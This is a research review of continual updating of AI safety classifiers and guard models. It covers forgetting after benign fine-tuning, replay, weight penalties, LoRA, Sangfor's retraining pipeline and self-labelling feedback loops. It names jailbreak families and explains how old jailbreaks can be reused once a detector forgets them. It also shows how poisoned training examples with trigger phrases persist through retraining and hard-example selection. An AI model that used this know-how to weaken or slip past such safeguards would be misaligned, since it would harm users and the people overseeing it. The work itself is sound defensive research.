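In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when companies adapt a guard model to a subject such as medicine or law using entirely harmless data. To imitate this, they fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords, counting outputs that neither refused nor helped as ambiguous.

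| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Ambiguous before | Ambiguous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B (IBM) | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Granite Guardian stopped refusing altogether, though it didn't help with any of the harmful requests either. WildGuard refused less often, and LlamaGuard refused slightly more often.

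Hossain and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations. In a working guard model, harmful and harmless prompts produce different patterns of activation. The researchers found the 32 directions that best captured this difference in each layer they examined, and called them the safety subspace. They measured separation in a layer as

‖*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)‖ / (*σ*(harmful) + *σ*(harmless))

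where *μ* is the average activation for each group and *σ* is how widely the group spreads around its average. In Granite Guardian's last layer, this score fell from 0.68 to 0. The safety subspace also accounted for 77% of the total change in activations. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models concentrate what they know about harm in a few directions, which makes them efficient but easy to damage.

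The other two models fit this explanation less well. LlamaGuard's separation score fell from 0.62 to 0.47, although it refused more often. WildGuard's score rose from 0.97 to 1.01, while its refusals fell from 35% to 5%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupted WildGuard's final decision rather than the subspace. That may be right, but separation alone still did not predict which models would fail.

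Their remedy adds a penalty for changes within the safety subspace. For a set of stored safety prompts *x*, the penalty is

average over *x* of the sum over layers of ‖*F* ⊙ *U*(*h(x; θ)* − *h(x; θ₀)*)‖²

The difference in brackets is how far a layer's activations have moved from those of the original model *θ₀*. *U* keeps only the part of this movement that lies in the safety subspace. *F* contains a weight for each direction, and ⊙ multiplies the movement in each direction by its weight. The weights are named after Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's output is to a change, but the method estimates them from the average squared activation in each direction. Training strengthens the whole penalty when the penalty's gradient points against the gradient of the new task.

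With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts, WildGuard 20% and LlamaGuard 25%. The method still relies on old data, since it compares the new model with the original on 80 stored prompts throughout training. Those prompts also have to cover the right harms. In a larger test of WildGuard, the overall attack success rate fell from its original 9.2% to 3.6%, but the rate for physical harm attacks rose from 0% to 10%. Hossain and colleagues attribute the rise to the small number of physical harm prompts in the stored set.

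The experiment is weak evidence about forgetting between attack classes. It used 20 prompts, so LlamaGuard's increase from 5% to 15% means three refusals instead of one. The keyword search also seems a poor fit for guard models, because LlamaGuard normally answers with "safe" or "unsafe" and a category code, not with an apology. Its 5% refusal rate before fine-tuning is more likely due to the scoring than to LlamaGuard missing 95% of harmful prompts.

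The training data is also a problem, because Alpaca teaches a model to answer instructions, whereas a guard model has to label them. After three passes through 2,000 such examples, Granite Guardian may have stopped producing labels at all, which would explain why every output was ambiguous. Several of its internal measurements are also exactly zero, including the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations. The two averages would have to be identical, so the zero could indicate a broken model or a numerical error. Fine-tuning on labelled jailbreaks keeps the output format intact and might do much less damage.

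Evidence from chat models suggests that a failure at the output can look like a total loss of knowledge. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 59.6%. Making each answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced that share to 2.1% without any further training. The phrase contained no information about which requests were harmful, so the model had probably kept much of that knowledge. Training on ten safety examples also brought the rate back to 0%.

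Similar checks would work on a guard model, though Guo and colleagues did not test one. A researcher could compare the probabilities the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", even if it would have written something else. If those probabilities still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the model would have lost its output format but kept its ability to detect harm.

### Evidence from malware detection

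Antivirus companies have faced a similar problem for longer. According to Rahman, Wright and Coull, the AV-TEST institute registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, so retraining on everything is expensive. The three researchers tested 11 methods for learning from new data without full retraining. None worked well at telling malware from harmless software as both changed from month to month.

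In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) compared training on only the newest data with training on all data so far. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds, each of which included both old and new test data.

| Task | Newest data only | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Windows: malware or harmless | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| Android: malware or harmless | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| Windows: name the malware family | 26.5% | 86.5% |
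| Android: name the malware family | 26.4% | 94.2% |

Forgetting was far worse when the classifier had to name malware families, which are groups of programs that share much of their code. Each round after the first introduced five new families, and training on only the newest data never used an old family's name as a correct answer again. The classifier could therefore reduce its loss by no longer predicting the old names.

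In the malware-or-harmless task, both labels appeared in every round, and many families recurred. Of the 913 families in the Windows data for January, 551 appeared again in February. Training on new data therefore also gave the classifier more examples of old families, much as deliberate replay would.

A guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" could lose more than the roughly three points lost on the malware-or-harmless task, even though that task is the closer match. Older malware recurred by chance in the new training data, which probably protected the detectors, but an update built from variants of one new jailbreak would contain few older attacks. A small average loss could also hide a large loss on a few families. If a guard model also names the type of harm, as the Llama Guard models do, an update on a single new category could make its category labels less accurate, as happened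 on the family task.

Ghiani and colleagues found that much of the loss was missed malware. On 237,042 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, a detector updated on only the data from each new three-month period caught 84.9% of malware from past and current periods, while one trained on all the accumulated data caught 92.3%.

Rahman and colleagues describe a "retrograde malware attack", in which an attacker reuses old malware, perhaps with small changes, after a detector has forgotten it. Old jailbreaks are at least as easy to reuse, since many are still on public websites and only have to be pasted in. Reuse is less dangerous if the language model behind the classifier has since learned to refuse the same prompts, but an operator can't count on that for every old attack.

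### Tests on successive jailbreaks

Two studies come closer to how a company would update its safety classifier for one attack after another. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a small classifier, based on GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, that was updated on ten types of jailbreak in turn. These included role-play prompts, a Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu. After each update, the classifier caught all 50 test prompts for the type it had just been updated on.

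The paper concludes that the classifier also still detects earlier attacks. But the test, as the paper describes it, checked each attack type only right after the update for that type. A 100% score for the first type, measured before the other nine updates, can't show whether those updates erased detection of it. The updates also used only unsafe prompts, so a classifier that learned to flag any strange-looking text could have scored 100% on every type.

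A separate experiment in *AdaptiveGuard* updated a fresh copy of the original classifier on each jailbreak type and tested it on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. Updating only a small set of added weights gave an F1 score of about 85%, while updating all the weights gave 80.0%. If "unsafe" is the positive class in that score, flagging all 954 prompts would score 80.3%. The fully retrained version may therefore have lost most of its ability to recognise harmless prompts, which is a plausible result of training on unsafe prompts alone.

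Ming and colleagues updated Sangfor's guardrail in six rounds, three for new jailbreak techniques and three for new harm categories. After each round, they measured its F1 score on every threat, including earlier ones. The table shows the results of applying the forgetting formula to those scores, starting from the first version trained on each threat.

| Threat, in order of training | Best earlier F1 | F1 after round 6 | Forgetting (points) |
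|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 96.7% | 96.2% | 0.4 |
| Misinformation about territory | 99.4% | 99.1% | 0.2 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.4 |
| Gambling | 99.0% | 98.2% | 0.8 |
| Role-play | 98.4% | 97.9% | 0.6 |

All five losses are below one point. Results varied more on a separate set of classical Chinese attacks reproduced from published research. F1 on that set ranged from 91.7% to 97.3% over the six rounds and ended 3.3 points below its best.

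Ming and colleagues trained each version from the base model on the examples they had kept from every earlier round, so these small losses don't show that a guard model resists forgetting. To measure the risk of updating on only the newest examples, someone would have to repeat the six rounds without the old ones, match the false positive rate each time, and retest every earlier threat.

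## Training methods that keep earlier attacks detectable

Developers have four main ways to train a classifier to detect a new attack and still detect earlier ones. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier rounds into the new training data. A weight penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for detecting earlier attacks. Adapter training changes only a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. Full retraining starts again from the base model and uses all the data collected so far.

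| Method | What developers keep | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A sample of old examples | Storage and a longer training run | The sample is too small or leaves out an attack class |
| Weight penalty | The old weights and an importance score for each | Two extra numbers per weight | A weak penalty allows forgetting and a strong one prevents learning |
| Adapter | The original weights | Little memory or computation | The adapter changes the scores of old attacks too |
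| Full retraining | Every example | Training time that grows with each round | Wrong labels and poison stay in the data |

### Replay

With replay, the loss has a second part:

*L* = *L*(new) + *λL*(replay)

The weight *λ* sets how much the old examples count in the loss. Because the loss includes old attacks, training corrects the classifier when it starts to miss them.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny language model on four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. Without replay, the model lost its accuracy on each task as it learned later ones, but replay prevented this entirely. They also compared two ways to calculate the replay loss on larger models. Penalising any change in the probabilities that the model assigns to old examples preserved old abilities better than training on those examples in the usual way. In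 a safety classifier, this penalty would push the model to give each stored prompt the same score as the previous version did, even if that score was wrong.

Their model wrote its own replay examples, so they didn't need to store any. This would be harder with a safety classifier, so storing past attacks is a safer choice. A classifier that outputs only a score can't write prompts, and a guard model that can write may not produce the jailbreaks its developers want it to keep detecting. When Marek and colleagues let a small Llama chat model write freely, it produced ordinary text, such as an essay on Cinderella.

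Replay also requires a model with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on so much text that it had little capacity left. Even with replay, it could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A guard model kept small for speed could reach a similar limit, though a few thousand labelled prompts contain far less information than a language.

The amount of replay needed depends on how damaging the new training is. In one stress test in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), further training on bare answers lowered a reasoning model's performance on what it had learned before by 72.9 points. A small dose of replay reduced the loss to 39.6 points, which is still very large. Replay can also slow learning if old examples take the place of new ones. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compared replay using random examples with replay using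 the same number of examples generated to cover the model's old tasks. Forgetting was 5.0% with the random examples and 3.5% with the generated ones, but the gain on the new task fell from 0.98 to 0.49 points. Classifier developers can usually avoid this slowdown by adding old examples without removing new ones, though training then takes longer.

When the store is small, it also matters which examples the developers replay. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained a chat model to resist nine kinds of prompt injection in turn. (A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model has to process.) They stored 60 attacks, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and measured how strongly the model preferred the safe one:

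*m* = log *p*(safe answer) − log *p*(unsafe answer)

Pairs with a low *m* were more likely to be chosen for replay. The researchers recalculated *m* before each round, since the model may handle an attack well in round 2 but poorly by round 6. With this method, 3.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 16.3% when every stored pair had the same chance of selection.

Even a well-chosen replay store didn't guarantee that a model kept its defence against earlier attacks. When Sood and colleagues kept the replay but switched to a training objective that learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's current answers, the defence rate on earlier attacks fell by an average of 23 points by the end of the sequence. Replaying old attacks therefore doesn't remove the need to retest them.

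### Penalties on changing important weights

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds this term to the loss:

sum over all weights *i* of (*λ*/2) · *Fᵢ* · (*θᵢ* − *θᵢ*(old))²

The term in brackets is how far a weight has moved from its old value. *Fᵢ* is the Fisher information for that weight, which measures how sensitive the model's output on old data is to changes in the weight. Moving an important weight therefore adds a large penalty, while unimportant weights can move freely.

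The three-weight classifier from the previous section shows how this can help. In March its weights were *u* = 2 for role-play, *v* = 0 for encoding and *b* = −1 for every prompt. No March prompt was encoded, so *v* had no effect on the March scores and its Fisher information is zero. A strong penalty would hold *u* and *b* in place during the June update and let *v* rise to, say, 4. The classifier would then correctly flag both the encoded attack (score 3) and the role-play attack (still 1), and correctly pass an ordinary harmless prompt (still −1).

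But if the June data contains harmless role-play requests that the classifier wrongly blocks, the same penalty makes the mistake hard to correct, because fixing it requires changing *u* or *b*. This conflict is common in large models, where many weights matter for both old and new attacks. EWC doesn't need old examples during the update, but developers have to calculate the Fisher information on old data beforehand and store it along with the old weights. For a guardrail of Sangfor's size, that means storing about 3.4 billion extra numbers.

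### A comparison on chat models

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared replay, penalties and related methods under the same conditions. They tested chat models, not classifiers. They first trained Llama 2 on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that sound similar. Then they fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or Python code and measured how many harmful requests it answered.

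The methods that used old safety examples stored only 250 to 500 of them, equal to 5% of the new data:

- Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the old model's raw output scores, and penalises the new model for moving away from them.
- A-GEM compares the gradients on new and stored examples. If they point in opposing directions, it removes the part of the new gradient that would increase the loss on the stored examples.
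- Refresh learning replays stored examples, but first takes a small step to unlearn some of what the model knows.

The other methods used no stored examples while learning the new task. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the model's internal representations of the new examples. MagMax trains normally, then merges the weight changes from safety training and the new task by keeping the larger change to each weight.

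| Method | Harmful requests answered after mathematics | Harmful requests answered after code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Methods that used stored examples preserved safety best. EWC allowed a lot of forgetting after training on mathematics and prevented much of the learning on code. Replay also worked better than a penalty alone in Dai and colleagues' image experiments, although they used a different kind of penalty.

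DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In a version of the mathematics test where a tenth of the new data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. DER's store contained only harmful prompts and refusals. A classifier team that replays only old attacks could create the same problem, so it should replay old harmless prompts too.

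Alssum and colleagues also increased the harmful share of the new data. When it reached 20%, the model trained with LwF answered 55.6% of harmful requests, while the model trained with DER, a replay method, answered 3.5%. This is some evidence that replay can resist crude poisoning, in which the bad examples conflict with the stored ones. It may not help against a planted trigger phrase, because the stored examples don't contain the phrase and so don't conflict with the poisoned ones.

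These results are only a rough guide to safety classifiers. The chat models changed tasks once, to one that had little to do with safety, whereas a classifier is updated many times, and each update changes the same decision between safe and unsafe.

### Small added adapters

The most common adapter method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

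*W′* = *W* + *c* · *BA*

Training changes only *B* and *A*, and *c* is a fixed scale. If *W* has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together have 32,768, or about 3% as many. Developers can easily undo a bad update by removing the adapter, which restores the original model exactly.

LoRA can train a safety classifier to about the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts safe or unsafe. At commonly used learning rates, full fine-tuning was about two percentage points more accurate. After they tuned both learning rates in the same way, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. They trained each model once on a single dataset, so the experiment doesn't measure forgetting.

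*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) appears to provide strong evidence that LoRA prevents forgetting. Pandey trained a text classifier on four language tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning, 15.5 with EWC and 0.6 with LoRA.

But the LoRA version was also less accurate at the end, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Average accuracy just after learning each task, calculated by adding the forgotten points back, was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. The LoRA version therefore had less to forget, which partly explains its low forgetting. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one.

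Other studies cast doubt on whether LoRA has a general advantage. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate could beat LoRA at both learning and remembering. In a test by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and still forgot more. In *GAIN* (2026), a low learning rate almost eliminated forgetting after training on one new subject, but after eight, performance on earlier subjects had fallen by an average of 10.2%. Alssum and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, including the one where ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests the model answered to 66%.

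Training an adapter while the original weights stay frozen can still make a classifier miss attacks it used to detect, because the adapter affects the output for every prompt. The loss doesn't penalise these misses unless the developers also replay the old attacks.

### AdaptiveGuard's updates

*AdaptiveGuard*, the small classifier updated on ten jailbreak types in turn, relies on LoRA to preserve what it has learned. It starts an update when a prompt looks unlike its training data. To measure this, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's internal activations *f(x)* to the average activations *μ* of the safe and the unsafe training prompts:

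*d(x)* = √[(*f(x)* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f(x)* − *μ*)]

The matrix *Σ* describes how widely the training prompts spread in each direction, so a difference counts for more in a direction where those prompts vary little. The system takes the smaller of the two distances and treats the prompt as novel if that distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training prompts fall below. In testing, the system marked 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts as novel, and 96.8% of the prompts it marked as novel were jailbreaks.

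The test may have been easy because the researchers trained the classifier only on prompts shorter than 100 characters. Many jailbreaks are much longer, so the detector may partly respond to length. It could also flag a long but harmless request as novel, and someone would have to label that request correctly before it was used for training.

The classifier reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of only two training prompts. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts changed by at most 0.4 points during the updates. *AdaptiveGuard* presents LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning (about 85% to 80%) as evidence that LoRA forgets less.

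But with "unsafe" as the positive class, 80% is about what a classifier would score by flagging all 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts in the test:

F1 = 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3%

After full fine-tuning, the score was between 80.0% and 80.1% for all ten attacks, although the training data ranged from ciphers to role-play. Ordinary forgetting would be unlikely to lower the score by the same amount after ten such different updates. The classifier may instead have been flagging almost every prompt, since one that flagged all 314 safe prompts and missed only four unsafe ones would score exactly 80.0%.

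The LoRA score is also hard to interpret. An F1 of 85.2% could mean that the classifier catches 90% of unsafe prompts and flags 43% of safe ones, or that it catches 80% and flags 16%. The stable score suggests that LoRA left the classifier's behaviour on ordinary prompts mostly unchanged. But the paper doesn't report retesting earlier jailbreaks after later updates, so the score doesn't show whether the classifier still detects them.

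Ming and colleagues later tested the method on Sangfor's six threats. Its novelty detector did not flag misinformation about territory or physical harm, because those requests look ordinary. The classifier therefore never updated on them, and its F1 scores were 18.8% and 70.1%. On the other four threats, the detector marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as novel, so the researchers trained the classifier on the whole batch. Its F1 scores there ranged from 86.4% to 94.5%, below Sangfor's own system on every threat. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing system, but it supports the concern that a detector for odd-looking text misses new kinds of harm.

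### How Sangfor prepares each update

Sangfor's Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG) system combines stored data with full retraining. Ming and colleagues report that it has been the company's main way to update its guardrail since April 2026.

A round starts when Sangfor's security team confirms a new jailbreak technique or harm category and collects at least 30 examples. Candidates come from customer reports, internal testing and published research. SESG also searches live traffic for subjects missing from the training data. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the conversation's average distance from the ten most similar training examples. If at least 30 conversations with unusually large distances form a cluster, a person decides whether they represent a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise.

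Language models then write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they take plain harmful and harmless requests from a pool of more than 100,000 and disguise both with that technique. For a new harm category, they write harmless requests on the same subject as the harmful ones. In the gambling round, a harmful request might ask which betting system is best for a dice game, and a harmless one might ask how banks can detect illegal flows of money. Automated checks look for wrong labels and gaps in coverage, and send faulty examples back for repair.

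Next, SESG selects the examples that the current guardrail can learn most from. It runs the guardrail eight times on each example and calls the example hard if the guardrail makes any mistake or its average confidence is 80% or lower. It keeps every hard example and some easy ones: up to half as many as the hard ones on the side that the guardrail already handles better, and up to a quarter as many on the other side.

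The selection is uneven because the guardrail's mistakes on each threat tend to go one way. The original version let through most harmful gambling requests but blocked two thirds of harmless role-play. Training only on hard examples would therefore use mostly harmful gambling requests and mostly harmless role-play, which could make the guardrail overcorrect. Ming and colleagues compared several selections on these two threats.

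| Training examples for the new threat | Harmful gambling caught | Harmless gambling flagged | Harmful role-play caught | Harmless role-play flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard examples, with more easy ones on the weaker side | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
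| SESG's selection | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

SESG's selection worked about as well as the full batch with 2,740 gambling examples and 2,235 role-play examples. Easy examples clearly help. The evidence for choosing ones that favour the stronger side is good for gambling but weaker for role-play, where the reverse choice lowered detection by 2.4 points but flagged slightly fewer harmless requests.

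### Sangfor's retraining and routing rule

After selection, SESG trains all the weights of a new guardrail on the examples it has kept from every round. Training probably starts from the base model each time, as Ming and colleagues say in their detailed method and experimental settings, although in their overview they say it starts from the current guardrail's weights. They explain that starting from the base model lets them discard a bad round without it affecting the next version.

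The system then chooses the next step based on the F1 score on the new threat and the largest drop in F1 on any earlier threat, compared with the current guardrail.

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90% | Generate new data |
| F1 on the new threat is at least 95%, and no earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points | Release the new version |
| Any other result | Run a corrective training stage |

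The corrective stage uses reinforcement learning on all the stored data. It rewards correct labels, penalises missed harmful requests more than false alarms, and puts extra weight on examples the model still gets wrong. If the model fails afterwards, SESG generates new data, and a person takes over if the system fails against the threat again.

Two of the six rounds needed this stage. The role-play round is informative because Ming and colleagues give scores from before and after it.

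| Threat | F1 before the round | F1 after retraining | F1 after the corrective stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 95.2% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| Misinformation about territory | 99.4% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 99.6% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Gambling | 98.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Role-play (the new threat) | 87.3% | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| Mathematical symbols (not yet in training) | 66.6% | 73.2% | 68.7% |

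After retraining, the scores on all four earlier threats fell by 1.5 to 2 points, although their examples were still in the training set. Full retraining therefore doesn't guarantee that performance on earlier threats is preserved. The corrective stage recovered nearly all of the loss but lowered the score on mathematical symbols, which the guardrail had not yet learned.

### Results over six rounds

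The losses on Sangfor's own earlier threats were all under one point. Scores on six general safety benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points from the original guardrail to the last version. Ming and colleagues repeated the six rounds with three other base models, and each finished above 95% on every threat.

When F1 on the independent set of classical Chinese attacks fell from 97.3% to 94.0%, the number of missed attacks more than doubled, from 26 to 56. The set contains 500 attacks and no harmless prompts, so false alarms can't affect the score, and the detection rate is F1 / (2 − F1). Detection therefore fell from about 95% to 89%. It had also been 89% in the first version trained on classical Chinese, and 85% in the next. Detection rose and fell between versions, and a new version could miss twice as many of these attacks as an earlier one while its scores on Sangfor's own tests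 barely changed.

The routing rule would have allowed these drops, because none exceeded five points of F1 in a single round. The rule also compares each version only with the previous one, so F1 on a threat could fall by four points in each of three rounds, or 12 points in total, and every version would still pass. This did not happen in the six rounds.

From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them to the security team. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little available text, because the models that write its training data are weak in such languages. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so its record provides little evidence about attacks that unfold over a long conversation.

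### The cost of retraining on everything

If round *k* starts with *N* original examples and each round adds *n* more, full retraining uses *N* + *kn* examples in that round. Over *K* rounds, the total is

*KN* + *nK*(*K* + 1)/2

Sangfor trained its original guardrail on about 200,000 examples, and each new threat adds roughly 2,400. At 14 threats every two months, the training set would double in about a year. If every run includes the original data and training time grows in proportion, training would then take 12 hours instead of six.

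Over those 84 rounds, Sangfor would process about 25 million examples with full retraining, compared with 200,000 if it trained only on the newest data and 400,000 if it replayed one old example for each new one. Full retraining is still practical for a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters, since Sangfor does each run on eight graphics processors. The case for replay is stronger with a much larger model or daily updates.

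Some difficulties don't depend on the size of the model. When the policy changes, the team has to relabel the data from every earlier round. It also has to keep old customer conversations to train on them again, which may conflict with a promise to delete them.

### Why full retraining keeps poison

Full retraining discards what the previous version learned, but the new version relearns anything that is still in the data. If an attacker gets 40 poisoned examples into the second round, every later version trains on them, even if the attacker never returns. They make up a smaller share of the data as it grows, but they still link the trigger phrase to the wrong label. Rolling back from version 5 to version 4 would therefore still leave the company with a poisoned classifier.

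The methods that need less compute can also preserve the effects of poisoning. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) notes that replay may reinforce poisoned patterns and that weight penalties may protect the weights that carry them. Adapters leave the original weights largely intact, including anything an attacker has already planted in them.

With full retraining, a team that finds poisoned examples can delete them and train again from the base model, so the new version isn't trained on them. This requires a record of where each example came from. If training instead continues from the current guardrail, as the overview of SESG describes, deleting the examples doesn't undo what the weights have already learned.

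SESG's selection step could also make poisoned examples more likely to stay in the training data. If an attacker adds a harmful request labelled "safe" and the current guardrail correctly classifies it as unsafe, the system counts this as a mistake by the guardrail. It then classes the example as hard and keeps it, while it may discard correctly labelled examples as too easy. The person who confirms the threat and the automated check on each label have to catch poisoned examples before this step.

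## Errors that a classifier feeds back into its own training

A safety classifier can make its next version worse even without an attacker. Its verdicts help determine which requests get an answer, which ones a person reviews and, in some systems, what label each one receives. If developers build the next training set from the resulting data, the old version's mistakes limit what the new one can learn.

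According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), a feedback loop exists if and only if the data available for retraining depends on the model's earlier decisions. Which errors persist depends on which examples the operator labels.

| What the operator labels | What the next version can't learn |
|---|---|
| Answers to requests that the classifier allowed | That some blocked requests were harmless |
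| Requests that the classifier flagged | That some allowed requests were harmful |
| All requests, using the classifier's own verdicts | That any of those verdicts was wrong |

A trigger that selects only odd-looking prompts for training has a similar effect, which is why AdaptiveGuard never updated on two kinds of misinformation.

### Blocked requests leave no answer to check

When a classifier blocks a request before the language model replies, no reply exists to show whether the block was right. This is the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the evidence needed to judge it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a company that made small loans and learned whether applicants would repay only if its loan officers approved them. D'Amour could therefore check a new system's decisions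 when it was stricter than the officers, but not when it was more lenient.

The same thing happens when a team compares two versions of a classifier. Suppose the new version would allow 5,000 requests a day that the current one blocks. If all of them are harmless, the new version makes 5,000 fewer errors a day, and if all are harmful, it makes 5,000 more. The width of this range, as a share of traffic, is

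(1 + *c*) × *P*(old version blocks, new version allows)

where *c* is the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed attack. With equal costs, *c* is 1 and the range covers 10,000 errors a day. More traffic doesn't narrow it unless someone labels the blocked requests.

False alarms can therefore last indefinitely. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves this for a simple family of models that receive labels only for the cases they accept. In its example, a tenth of cases belong to a group that shares no features with the rest. The group should be accepted by a narrow margin, but noise in the early data can push the model's estimate just below the cutoff. The model then rejects the whole group, receives no more labels for it and never corrects the mistake. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues,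 2021) describes the same problem in lending. For a safety classifier, the group might be harmless questions on a rare subject, such as which plants are poisonous to horses.

One old remedy, known as apple tasting, is to accept at random some cases that the classifier would reject, in order to learn their labels. According to Jiang and colleagues, an earlier study of spam filters found this less effective than retraining on the accepted messages. With a safety classifier, it could also send someone a dangerous answer. But an AI company, unlike a lender, can check a rejected case without accepting it, either by reading the blocked prompt or by running it through the language model without sending the answer to anyone.

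### Ten months of self-labelling

Self-labelling means retraining a classifier on labels that it or its previous version assigned. If *fₖ₋₁* is the version from the previous round and *Xₖ* is the set of new prompts, the training set for round *k* is

*Dₖ* = *Dₖ₋₁* ∪ {(*x*, *fₖ₋₁(x)*) for every *x* in *Xₖ*}

Piet and colleagues found that training a classifier on its own labels could work as well as using human labels, even though this would seem certain to preserve errors. Their JailbreaksOverTime dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for templates that worked. The researchers used archived vote counts to simulate which templates people would have chosen each day, and paired each copy of a template with a different harmful request.

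The researchers trained a detector with 3 billion parameters on human labels from the first month. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on all the data so far. They compared this self-labelling detector with one retrained each week on human labels, and with the fixed detector, whose misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

| Training after the first month | Attacks detected at 1% false positives | Attacks detected at 0.1% false positives |
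|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with self-labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Piet and colleagues credit the slow drift of jailbreaks. Most new jailbreaks were similar enough to older ones that the current classifier labeled them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next small change.

The dataset probably made this easier than it would be in practice. Each JailbreakChat template appears about 40 times on average, and the site supplied fewer than two new ones a week. Many of each week's prompts therefore reused a template that the classifier had already seen with a different request.

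### When self-labels did worse than no retraining

In further tests, Piet and colleagues changed one or two conditions at a time. The table shows the share of attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Condition | Never retrained | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of starting labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of starting labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
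| One month of starting labels, only the most uncertain half of new data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| One month of starting labels, small trained head on a frozen model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The first detector was trained on only one week of human-labeled prompts, which varied too little for it to label the following weeks reliably, and later versions trained on its mistakes. Retraining less often made this worse, because an older detector then labeled prompts that had drifted further from its training data.

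Choosing the most uncertain prompts saves effort when people supply the labels, because people can resolve the uncertainty. When the classifier supplies the labels itself, this method selects the examples it is most likely to get wrong. If 10 of 1,000 self-labels are wrong and all 10 are in the uncertain half, keeping only that half doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%. Sangfor can train mostly on hard examples because it labels them according to how it generated them, not by the guardrail's verdicts.

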